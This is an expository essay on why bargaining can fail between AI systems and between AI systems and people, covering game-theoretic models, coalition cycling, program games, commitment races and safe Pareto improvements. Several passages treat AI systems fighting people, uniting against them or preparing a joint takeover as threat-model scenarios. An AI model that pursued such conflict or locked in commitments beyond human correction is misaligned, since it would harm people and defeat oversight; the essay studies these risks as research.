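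The loss depends on how likely the different values are. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a recent proof by Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang that the best feasible procedure always achieves at least half of the possible gains.

Greater intelligence would not remove this loss, because the theorem already assumes that both parties bargain as well as possible. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest models tested left some gains from trade unrealised. AI systems could avoid the loss only if one of the theorem's conditions changed. They might prove to each other how much they value the item being traded, or a common owner might order or pay them to trade.

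The theorem also does not apply when both sides know that a good deal exists. If the object is certainly worth more to the buyer than to the seller, a fixed price between the seller's highest possible value and the buyer's lowest always works. Similarly, if A and B agree that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, both do better with a 60/40 split than by fighting, whatever their hidden costs. A mediator could propose that split, but A may refuse it if A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand instead, since the gamble described earlier was worth 69 units to A.

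### Promises that do not bind

Two parties who hide nothing can still fail to agree if one is about to become stronger. Suppose that B now has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, but an upgrade will soon raise A's chance from 40 to 80 per cent. The 100 units can't be divided until after the upgrade, and each party would lose 15 units by fighting. B can expect 60 − 15 = 45 units by fighting now. If B waits, A can expect 80 − 15 = 65 by fighting, so A won't accept a split that leaves B more than 35. B therefore does better by fighting now.

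Yet both would do better with an even split than with a fight, from which A can expect only 25 units. A would gladly promise B 50 units today, but B knows that A would have every reason to demand more after the upgrade. Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when the amount one side can secure by fighting grows, from one round to the next, by more than the parties save by not fighting. In the example, A's amount rises by 40 units, from 25 to 65, while peace saves only 30. If the upgrade raised A's chance of winning to just 65 per cent, A could secure 50 units by fighting, a rise of 25. B could then hope for up to 50 by waiting, and they might avoid a fight.

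The same condition covers fights that begin because striking first gives an advantage. Suppose that A and B are equally strong, but whichever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each can expect 55 units from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 units gives both that much. A system that continues to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

A concession can also shift power if the disputed thing is a source of strength. Computing power is an obvious example, because a system that gains more of it can run more copies of itself. Concessions that each shift power only slightly need not lead to war. The danger is a concession that crosses a threshold and shifts power sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass. In one version of Powell's model, if fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, war is certain only if a single concession raises one side's chance of victory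 by at least 25 percentage points.

Keeping the peace can also use up a lot of resources. Suppose A and B split 100 units every night, but each spends 20 of its 50 guarding against the other and keeps only 30. A fight that eliminated one of them would give each an even chance of keeping all 100 from then on, worth 50 a night on average. Over enough nights, the extra 20 a night would outweigh any one-off losses from fighting. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war.

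Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power between AI systems and people. Models improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may learn to improve themselves. How sudden the jumps look depends partly on how researchers score the tests. Even so, a new version can replace an old one overnight, while armies take years to build.

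All three reasons also apply to disputes between AI systems. People can expect to grow weaker relative to AI systems, but if two AI systems improve at the same pace, their odds against each other stay the same. The danger comes from uneven progress, for example if one developer releases a much better model months before its rival. If neither system knows which of them will improve first, both may have a reason to act early.

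AI systems might also have better remedies. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they compensated each other for gains in territory. A could give B a copy of the software behind its own upgrade, which is far easier than sharing an army. AI systems may also be able to bind themselves through their code, though this ability will prevent a deal if both commit in advance to incompatible demands. Without such remedies, unenforceable promises are probably a greater danger between AI systems than between states, because the balance of power could change much faster.

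Commitment problems also explain long disputes better than hidden information does. Powell notes that fighters in a long war usually learn what the other side can do. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Greater certainty can even lead to war, as it did in 1939, when Britain became surer that it could not satisfy Hitler and chose to fight. Since AI systems can exchange thousands of offers in minutes, they might learn quickly from each other's refusals. If they stayed deadlocked long after that, the more likely cause would be that neither could trust the other to keep a deal.

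### Prizes that cannot be split

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise, such as a throne or control of a machine that each system needs in full. Fearon considered this a possible cause of war but not a common one. The parties can usually take turns, compensate the loser or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts.

Powell argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of bargaining failure. Suppose that A and B cannot split a prize worth 100 units. A fight that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 45 units to A and 25 to B, as before. Drawing lots with the same odds and no fighting is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both should prefer the draw. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it could still expect 25 units from a fight, so it has reason to break its promise to accept the result.

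Indivisible stakes are probably a weaker cause of bargaining failure between AI systems than between states. AI systems can divide computing time very finely and compensate each other for small concessions, and they have no citizens who would refuse a compromise such as two kings taking turns on the throne. A choice between two designs for a joint successor would be harder to split. The systems could draw lots, but the loser would have to accept a successor built to its rival's design.

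### Keeping a fight limited

Goldstein's third cause, after information failures and power shifts, is missing focal points, which mainly affects how destructive a fight becomes. Each side would rather hold back if the other does too, but it has to trust the other to do so, as with the two systems preparing a joint takeover. States often use focal points, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, to judge where the other side will stop.

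A war between people and AI systems would lack many of these. For example, AI systems might have no cities that people could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own. Two AI systems would be better matched, since each would have data centres, running copies and stored models. They could agree to leave the stored models alone. They would have no precedents to follow, but Fearon doubts that two parties who can talk would fail to solve a problem of pure coordination.

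One of Goldstein's proposals for keeping the peace between AI systems and people is to build AI systems with many different architectures, so that they would find it hard to unite against people. But this could also make disputes among the AI systems harder to settle, because systems that think very differently may be less able to agree on who would win a fight or where to stop one.

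## Why coalitions of three or more can stall

When only two systems bargain, each must make a deal with the other or go without one. With three, each has a choice of partner but risks being left out of a deal between the other two. This can speed up an agreement, because the others may replace a system that holds out, but it can also make every agreement unstable.

Game theorists study this with a game called divide-the-dollar. Suppose that the shared machine will run any schedule for its 100 units that two of the three systems sign, and that nobody gets anything without a schedule. A and B plan to take 50 units each. C, which would get nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 40, which both prefer. A then offers C 50 and keeps 50, so B has a reason to outbid A. This is called a majority cycle, because two of the three systems would always prefer some other division.

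No division escapes the cycle, because the core is empty. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by acting alone. In any core division, A and B must have at least 100 units between them, because otherwise they could sign a schedule for all 100 and both get more. The same goes for B and C, and for A and C. The three pairs' totals therefore add up to at least 300 units. This sum counts each system twice, so the three systems must have at least 150 units together. The machine has only 100, so no division is in the core.

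If any two systems could secure only 60 units without the third, the core would not be empty. An even split would be stable because it would give each pair about 67. Ray (2006) uses the same calculation in *Binding Agreements II* to show that the core is empty whenever a pair can secure more than two-thirds of what all three can.

The original machine, which needed all three signatures, had the opposite problem. There were many stable deals, and the systems disagreed about which to choose. No pair could get more than its 40 default units without the third system, so the core contained every division that used all 100 units and gave each system at least 20.

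### Cycling without delay

A cycle of possible offers delays a deal only if the parties keep making those offers. The rules prevent this in the basic model in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989). A randomly chosen player proposes a division, and the game ends if a majority accepts it. If not, a player is again chosen at random to propose, but the prize is worth less because of the delay.

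Suppose three identical players divide a prize of 100 units by majority vote, and each refusal cuts the prize's value by a tenth (a discount factor of 0.9). Each player can expect a third of the prize in a new round, so waiting is worth 30 units today. The proposer needs one other vote, so it offers 30 units to a second player and keeps 70. The second player accepts because refusing would bring no more. The third player gets nothing. It would offer the second player 40, but the vote has already ended the bargaining.

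The agreement is immediate only because the vote is final. If the schedule could be changed at any time, C could reopen the bidding as soon as A and B had signed. The machine would still always be running somebody's jobs, so repeated rescheduling might waste little unless each change discarded hours of unfinished work. The prediction of immediate agreement also assumes that players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Without that restriction, the game has many other equilibria.

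Letting players amend a proposal before the vote can bring delay back. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) study a version in which another player, chosen at random, either endorses each proposal or replaces it. The proposer can guarantee a vote only by satisfying everyone who might be chosen, but does better by satisfying a few and risking an amendment. With 51 very patient players, the proposer satisfies only seven of the other 50, and a deal takes about six extra rounds on average, compared with the one that Baron and Ferejohn had calculated. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) also found longer delays in an experiment when people could amend proposals.

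Six extra rounds make almost no difference if each takes a second. But if each round halves the value of the prize, Britz and Gersbach's 51 players wait four rounds on average and keep only a third of the value. AI systems could face similar losses if their owners had to approve every draft, or if the prize lost value quickly.

### Coalitions that are too small

Leaving a player out is wasteful when each additional member would make the group more productive, unlike in divide-the-dollar. For games of this kind, Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993) showed in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* that fully rational players may delay agreement or form coalitions that are too small. Ray, a coauthor, gives simple examples of both.

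Suppose A can produce 100 units of work with either B or C, and 120 with both, while B and C can produce nothing without A. Anyone who refuses an offer gets to make the next one, so A must give each partner about 50 units, which is what the partner could get by forming a pair with A. Including C as well as B would add only 20 units, but A would have to give C about 50. A therefore teams up with B alone, and the extra 20 units are lost. This happens even though the core is not empty. It contains, for example, the split that gives A 100 units and B and C 10 each, which no coalition could improve on. If only A could make offers, it would include both partners, because it could keep the whole gain.

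More generally, Ray shows that patient players will all join a single coalition, no matter who proposes first, only if no smaller group produces more per member. Here the pair produces 50 units per member and the trio only 40. The model also assumes that a coalition's members leave the bargaining for good once they sign. If A and B could reopen their deal, they could admit C for a small share and all three would gain. This helps explain why three players always end up together in Heitzig's model, where parties can cancel agreements.

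The example of delay has four systems, A, B, C and D. Any two of B, C and D can produce 100 units together, but A can produce only 50 with any of them. If A makes an offer now, its partner will want about 50 units, because it could get that much from either of the other two. That would leave A with nothing. A does better by making an offer it knows will fail. Once two of B, C and D have paired off, A can split 50 units evenly with the third. Ray warns against taking this delay too seriously, since it would disappear if A could pass its turn.

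### Why unanimity gets harder with numbers

If everyone has to agree, each extra party is one more that could refuse. When each party independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, five parties all accept it 59 per cent of the time and twenty parties only 12 per cent. This alone would not stop AI systems that negotiate quickly, because if every new proposal had the same 12 per cent chance, twenty systems would need about eight attempts on average, which might take a few seconds.

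Private information is a greater obstacle. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied groups that must decide unanimously whether to accept a proposal, when each member alone knows how much it would gain or lose. They proved that, under mild conditions and with independent private values, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that agreeing is efficient.

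Suppose a large group of systems is considering a new scheduling program. Each system has an even chance of gaining 30 units from it or losing ten, and only that system knows which. If the gains and losses were public, each gainer could pay about 15 units to a loser, leaving the gainers 15 units better off and the losers five. When gains and losses are private, a gainer can pose as a loser and receive 15 units instead of paying 15. In a group of two, this lie might well stop the plan, which gives the gainer a reason to be honest. In a group of a thousand, one report hardly affects the decision, so every gainer has a reason to lie and nobody is left to compensate the losers.

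Lehrer and Neeman (2000) make this argument in general terms in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* and cite a case from the American oil industry. When several owners drill into one oil field, they can waste less by running it as a single unit. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the country's first oil discovery, as many as 60 per cent of Oklahoma's fields and 80 per cent of Texas's were still not fully run this way, despite general agreement that it was efficient.

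The calculation with probabilities of 0.9 treats every answer as honest, so a better offer or another attempt can help. Neither helps under Mailath and Postlewaite's result, which covers every voluntary procedure that the group funds without outside money, however many attempts it allows. Their result is also much worse than the one for a sale between two parties, where the best procedure still captured 84 per cent of the possible gains. The group could avoid this outcome if an outsider compensated the losers, or if a majority could overrule them.

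Large groups can also stall when nobody hides anything. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model (*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, 2023), each player can commit before every round to reject any offer below some minimum, but the commitment binds only some of the time. If agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which the players demand so much that a deal can pass only when at most one of the players responding to the proposer is bound by their commitment.

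Suppose that each vow binds half the time and that each round of delay destroys a tenth of the remaining value. In this equilibrium, three players have a 75 per cent chance of reaching a deal in each round and lose about 3 per cent of the value on average. Ten players have a 2 per cent chance and lose about 83 per cent. These losses are not inevitable, because players may settle on a less wasteful equilibrium in some cases. The delay disappears if a deal can pass with one party against it, because the players then compete to be included.

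### When two blocs face each other

Forming blocs makes agreement easier only if the members of each bloc can settle differences among themselves more easily than with outsiders, or let someone decide for them. Suppose twenty systems must all accept a deal, and each accepts independently with probability 0.9. All twenty accept 12 per cent of the time. If they form two blocs of ten, and each bloc accepts with probability 0.9, both blocs accept 81 per cent of the time. But if every member of a bloc has a veto, each bloc accepts only 35 per cent of the time, and both accept 12 per cent of the time, the same as without blocs.

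Blocs also reduce the number of combinations to consider. Three agents can sort themselves into groups in five ways, but fifteen can do so in about 1.4 billion. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues) puts the practical limit for checking every combination at about fifteen agents. Today's computers can check more, but the count grows so fast that adding a few more agents would exceed their limit too.

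How a bloc makes decisions also affects the deals it gets. *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately* (Konrad and Cusack, 2013) models a seller who offers one item to each of two buyers at take-it-or-leave-it prices. Suppose each item is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its buyer, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. The items are worth nothing to the seller, who does not know the buyers' values.

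| How the buyers decide | Price per item | Average gain per buyer | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 50 | 12.5 | 75% |
| As a bloc in which each has a veto | 33 | 14.8 | 59% |
| As a bloc that shares information and money | 41 | 13.7 | 82% |

The veto makes the seller ask for less, because one refusal now loses both sales. This benefits the buyers, but worthwhile trades fail more often. If the buyers pool their information and money, one buyer's high valuation can make up for the other's low one, and the three parties together do better than they would with separate deals. A bloc whose members only have vetoes is thus more likely to cause a stall than one whose members can compensate each other.

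Vetoes can also make a bloc less willing to compromise. Konrad and Cusack describe work by Manzini and Mariotti in which a group bargains much as if it had sent its most reluctant member. Suppose two such groups are dividing 100 units, and each has three members whose minimum acceptable shares for the group are 35, 40 and 55 units. Each group would insist on 55, so they could not agree. If each followed its middle member instead, they would need only 80 units between them and could make a deal.

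Members may also want their group to bargain harder than they would alone. *Collective Screening* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) explains that this happens because a member may not control the group's later offers. A tough early offer reveals more about what the other side will accept, which reduces later disagreement within the group, but the other side is also more likely to refuse it.

Blocs can also restore a need for unanimity that the voting rule had removed. Suppose a schedule needs signatures from four of five systems. Miettinen and Vanberg's result suggests a quick deal, since the others can replace any system that demands too much. But if three of the systems form one bloc and two form another, and each bloc signs only as a whole, neither can reach four signatures without the other. Each bloc can then veto the schedule, so competition no longer keeps demands low. The two blocs face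 the same problems as any two parties, such as bluffing and non-binding promises.

This standoff lasts only while the blocs hold together. The bloc of three needs one more signature, so it can offer one member of the pair a larger share to defect. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, coalitions of coding agents sometimes broke down into bidding wars of this kind. Lasting deadlock is therefore more likely when outsiders cannot get a bloc's members to defect by offering them more, for instance because each bloc consists of copies of one model working for one owner.

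Parties do not always gain by forming a bloc. If three systems, A, B and C, must all agree and have an equal say, each can expect a third of the prize. If B and C merge and bargain with A as one party, an even split gives A half and leaves B and C with a quarter each, a paradox pointed out by the economist John Harsanyi. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) builds on the explanation that merging leaves B and C with one chance to make proposals instead of two. In one example, giving larger coalitions more chances to propose turned joining forces from a disadvantage into an advantage.

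People sometimes form blocs when theory predicts they will not. *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* reports an experiment in which two players could bargain with a third either separately or together. The theory predicted separate bargaining, because only one of the two had an interest in joining, but many pairs did so anyway. Joining did not significantly change their own payoffs, but it reduced the third player's. If AI systems behaved similarly, they might form more blocs than their interests justify.

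### What copying changes

Most of these models assume a fixed set of players who know each other's goals and can enforce their deals. Software agents can violate all three assumptions.

Copying matters most when it gives a system more votes or more turns to propose. If A could register two extra copies of itself as separate systems, it would have three of the five votes and could take the whole machine under majority rule. Under unanimity, extra votes would add nothing because A already has a veto, but extra chances to propose might help. In Vidal-Puga's model, two players who must agree on how to divide 100 units can expect 50 each. If one of them teams up with a partner who contributes nothing, their side can expect 67, because it makes two-thirds of the proposals. Vidal-Puga was not writing about software, but a software agent could create such partners very easily. Assigning votes and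 turns to owners rather than to each running program would prevent this, if everyone could tell who owned each agent.

Private information might also be less of a problem among copies of one model. Mailath and Postlewaite assume that the players' private values are independent, whereas copies may want similar things. Lehrer and Neeman point to earlier work showing that even slight correlation between values can make almost any decision rule workable. They doubt that this helps real groups much, because the rule's designer would need to know what each member believes about particular others. A designer might learn this more easily for copies of a well-studied model. But if the copies serve different users, much of what they want depends on those users, so their values may still be independent.

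An owner can also rewrite an agent's instructions during a negotiation, so the agent may reject terms it would have accepted an hour earlier. Even without new instructions, its preferences may be inconsistent. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that old models such as GPT-4 were unreliable at choosing between coalitions of similar value.

Deals are harder to enforce if an owner can shut down the agent that signed and start a new copy that has not. If the deal bound only the old copy, a rival could use a better bid to break up any coalition, and the majority cycle would start again. A, B and C can avoid this as long as the machine enforces the signed schedule, whichever copies are running. A promise not to poach each other's partners would be easier to escape, because the machine does not control whom the agents talk to.

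## Bargaining between agents that can commit through code

An owner can escape a deal by replacing the agent that signed it, but could also use code to make deals harder to escape. Unlike a person, a software agent could let a rival read its decision procedure. It could also hand the negotiation to a successor that can only follow fixed instructions, or put resources under a program that releases them once certain conditions hold. These abilities would weaken two of the causes of war that Fearon identified, hidden information and promises that do not bind.

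The behaviour of today's language models comes from billions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers does not reliably show what a model will do in a new situation. In the near term, it is more practical to surround the model with a short conventional program that controls what it may sign.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study an idealized version of this in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then chooses that player's moves. Suppose that A and B play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, without programs, both defect because each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

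Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, both cooperate and get 3 points. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets 1 point at most, so neither player gains by switching.

Exact matching is fragile because the program compares text rather than behavior. One extra blank space in B's copy would make both programs defect. Two companies that write their programs separately would almost never produce the same file, even if both wanted to cooperate.

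*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines sturdier designs. One cooperates with a small probability, say 10 per cent, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in turn, but each step has a 10 per cent chance of ending the chain with cooperation, so both eventually cooperate. A program that always defects averages only 1.3 points against this design, less than it would get by cooperating. Another design cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two programs of this kind cooperate with each other, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

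Oesterheld proved that these two designs also cooperate with each other. Cooperation can still fail with a more cautious design. Suppose it cooperates only with programs that defect against a constant defector at least 95 per cent of the time. The program that cooperates 10 per cent of the time regardless of its opponent fails this test, so the cautious program defects against it.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can make many outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma stable besides mutual cooperation, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its score. Here that minimum is 1 point. For example, B could always cooperate while A defects half the time, which gives A 3.5 points on average and B 1.5. B would get at most 1 by deviating. A prefers this arrangement to equal cooperation, and B prefers its mirror image. So although the players agree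 on what cooperation means, once they can make binding promises they have to bargain over which stable outcome to choose.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which readable code does not prevent bargaining failure. Two AI assistants must choose a time for their owners to meet. Slot 1 gives the first assistant's owner 3 points and the other owner 1, and slot 2 does the reverse. Slot 3 gives each owner 1 point, and no meeting gives them nothing. Each owner expects the other's program to yield if theirs insists, so each submits a program that always insists on its owner's favourite slot, and the owners never meet. Each program can read the other's code, but neither has instructions for using what it reads.

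### Racing to commit

In a game of chicken, two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Suppose a driver who goes straight gets 5 points if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both go straight, they crash and get −9 each. A can win by visibly throwing out its steering wheel, because B must then choose between 1 point and a crash. B can do the same to A. If both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

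Both drivers know this, but each is still strongly tempted to go first. If both would swerve when neither has committed, a driver does better on average by throwing out the wheel whenever the chance that the other has already done so, unseen, is below one in six. So a careful driver might accept a 15 per cent risk of a crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could get caught in commitment races. An agent that judges actions purely by their consequences gives in to credible threats, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. It therefore gains by committing before it learns what its rivals have committed to. This puts pressure on agents to commit before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo expected the problem to be worse for AI systems than for people, partly because a system may be able to bind itself permanently by altering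 its code. Reputation may also restrain a system less if its threats are devastating enough. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough that the races deserved much more attention.

Agents can try to avoid locking in incompatible demands by adding an escape clause to their commitments. Agent A, for example, could commit to demand 60 of 100 units unless it finds that agent B has locked in an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that B could exploit the clause by locking in a high demand, so A may prefer an unconditional commitment. If verification takes time, both agents may bind their successors to demand 60 before either learns what the other has done.

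*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, proposed that superintelligent systems could avoid commitment races by refusing to simulate each other until they had committed, so that neither could influence the other's choice. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the scheme might stop a small overlap in demands from escalating into disaster.

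### Different ideas of a fair split

Agents that take their time can still make incompatible demands if they disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One regards as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Years later the two systems meet, and their commitments force them into a war.

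A game in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* shows how three reasonable principles can lead to three different choices. Two people want to attend a concert together. Bach gives the first person 4 points and the second 1, Stravinsky gives them 2 each, and going to different concerts gives them nothing. Bach produces the largest total, while Stravinsky is best for the worse-off person. Tossing a coin between the two concerts gives them 3 and 1.5 points on average, which has the largest product and is therefore the Nash solution.

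Stastny and colleagues, who devised this version, trained simple learning agents separately and then paired them. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, the pairs typically cooperated. In games like the concert choice, pairs that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different principles did much worse. Agents that could switch principles failed only when their lists of acceptable principles had nothing in common. But a flexible agent paired with a rigid one ended up following the rigid agent's principle. Flexible agents therefore avoid stalls but can be exploited, which gives each owner a reason to build a rigid agent. These agents were far simpler than today's language models, so the experiment illustrates how such failures arise but not how common they would be now.

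Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have failed to resolve the Cuban missile crisis. They could have used different rules to decide which deals were acceptable, or started with different assumptions about whether a threat was a bluff. They could not easily agree on a common rule, because each rule would favour one of them and the choice would be another bargaining problem that could fail in the same way.

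Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to solve the problem than the systems they build. Developers do not yet know which rule would favour their own system, but they know that a war would hurt them all. They could agree to train compatible systems or build one system together. This advantage will shrink as they learn more about what they would lose under each rule.

### Before and after the programs are fixed

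Commitment races and clashes over fairness both depend on what the agents know when they commit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes how this knowledge might develop. In the model, two agents dispute a resource, and their dealings are divided at a time *T*, the first moment at which each agent knows the single program that the other has committed to.

An agent can make partial commitments before *T*. For example, A could bind itself never to accept less than half of the resource, and leave open how much more it will demand. It could also hand its remaining choices to a successor trained to make decisions in a particular way. Partial commitments let an agent make a claim early and settle the details after it has learned more. It can spend the rest of its time preparing, for instance by thinking through strategies or developing better ways to prove its commitments.

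An agent can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, such as a server they both trust. Closing a channel can protect an agent from pressure. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it will. In the meantime, B could lock in a demand for 70 per cent, hoping that A will find out and give way. If A visibly closes its channel, B can see that an early demand would not influence A. But B might close its channel too, and both would then commit without knowing what the other had done.

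After *T*, the programs bargain. Each reports its demand and what it will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a fight. One of DiGiovanni's sample programs demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half, and fights if they disagree. If it meets a program that has committed to demanding 70 per cent, the demands add up to more than 100 per cent and a fight follows.

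Most work on program games looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best reply to the programs the others actually chose. DiGiovanni does not assume an equilibrium, because the agents commit while still uncertain about each other and nothing ensures that their guesses are right. Each assistant in the scheduling example made the best choice given what it expected, and the result was still the worst possible. The model also allows agents to commit at different times, gain new abilities and follow different theories of rational choice.

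The model is too general to predict how often bargaining would fail. It has only two agents, so it does not cover coalitions, and it leaves out private information. DiGiovanni doubts that private information would change which remedies look most promising. That is plausible for a remedy that takes effect only after talks have failed, because such a remedy can limit the damage whatever caused the failure.

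### Keeping the demands and replacing the fight

DiGiovanni's remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. The agents keep their demands but agree on a less destructive response if those demands clash.

Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a fight over 100 units, and the fight would do 100 units of damage to each of them. Each has locked in a demand for 60 units, which would lead to a fight. Their programs could include a clause that applies if the demands clash and the other program has the same clause. Under this clause, the agents draw lots with the same odds instead of fighting, and the winner takes all 100 units.

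| What happens when the demands clash | Winner gets | Loser gets | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| They draw lots | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both give up their claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The draw leaves the winner and the loser each 100 units better off than the fight would. Neither agent has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness, and the clause changes nothing if their demands are compatible. In this example, a fight would be so damaging that the loser has no reason to break its promise to accept the draw.

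However, the clause makes it safer to hold out. Suppose that A demands 60 units and B, fearing a fight, would have settled for 40. With the clause, B can expect 50 by refusing. A therefore has good reason to accept the clause only if accepting it will not lead B to demand more. A must also expect that agents without the clause will not bargain harder against agents that have it. A and B must also choose the same clause, and they would have to bargain over that choice if A wanted a draw weighted in its favour and B wanted an even one.

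DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found a way to partly overcome these obstacles. Each program lists the fallbacks it would accept, and the programs choose from those on both lists. They proved that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, no agent expects to lose by accepting fallbacks that guarantee each agent at least as much as its worst efficient deal. In the example, an agent's worst efficient deal is the 0 units it would get by conceding everything. A fallback that is no better for the other side than conceding everything gives that side no new reason to refuse a deal.

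The agents may do better than this, but the result does not guarantee it. Macé and colleagues explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that A may be confident that B will propose the fallback A likes best, and so insist on that one. If B is equally confident about A and insists on its own favorite, their proposals do not match. The guarantee would keep A and B from losing 50 units each, but it would not ensure that each gets the 50 units a draw is worth.

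This makes the result more useful against fights than against deadlock. When A, B and C fail to agree on a schedule for the shared machine, each still gets 20 units, which is more than it would get from the efficient schedule it likes least. The guarantee therefore adds nothing. They could agree in advance to split the machine evenly if talks fail, but an agent that hoped for more than a third would have a reason to refuse.

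A related idea, the surrogate goal, protects an agent against threats. An owner builds a successor that also cares about something the owner does not value, such as a particular file. The successor gives in to threats against the file as readily as to threats against the owner's real interests. If the file is slightly easier to threaten, a rival will threaten it instead, and the owner loses nothing of value if the rival carries out the threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann published it a year later.

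*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments, illustrated with a game of chicken that has the payoffs given earlier. The players secretly write "dare" or "swerve" instead of driving. If both write "dare", they both swerve but pay an outsider 12 points each. Each ends up with −9, the same as in a crash, so neither has a reason to write anything other than what they would have done on the road. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth two-thirds of a point on average, and the players can share whatever the outsider pays for it.

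Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes. Payments made safe improvements available considerably more often, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since money can shift gains from one player to the other.

Several problems remain unsolved. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues covers any number of players, but it assumes that each submits its own program independently. It therefore leaves out races in which one agent may see another's commitment first, and blocs whose members commit together. An agent must also be able to check what its rival would have demanded in a situation that never arose. In the research agenda, DiGiovanni adds that the published procedure offers its fallback too freely, which leaves agents open to exploitation, though this looks straightforward to fix.

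Early decisions could also rule out these remedies. For good safety reasons, a developer might forbid its system from changing its values without human approval. The system then could not adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency if nobody was available to approve it.

### Would more capable agents bargain better?

Some people expect the problem to disappear as AI systems improve, because developers will select for systems that coordinate well, and a system able to plan a war should also see that drawing lots is less destructive. DiGiovanni partly agrees and expects advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't certain enough to consider work on the problem unnecessary. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that the models of the time were mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material. Newer models may well do better.

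No demand is uniquely rational. When A and B are dividing 100 units, A does best to accept 30 if it is sure that B will insist on 70, but to demand 70 if it is sure that B will accept 30. More intelligence helps A work out the best response to what it expects, but A's and B's expectations depend on each other. Macé and colleagues note that even arbitrarily capable agents may begin with different assumptions and so make incompatible demands.

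This reply shows that capable agents can fail, but not that they often will. To agree, they need only make compatible demands, not find a uniquely correct split. People regularly do this without sharing a theory of fairness. When two parties are in identical positions, every impartial rule treats them equally. Systems trained on much the same human writing may also learn the same conventions. Torges grants that capable agents might reason their way to a rule they can all accept, but sees no guarantee that training would favour this kind of reasoning.

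Training could hide the problem, because a system usually learns to bargain with partners similar to itself. Torges compares this to differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one person offers another a share of some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western students' average offers were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, but averages across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. A person who had learned what to expect in one of these societies could easily misjudge an offer in another.

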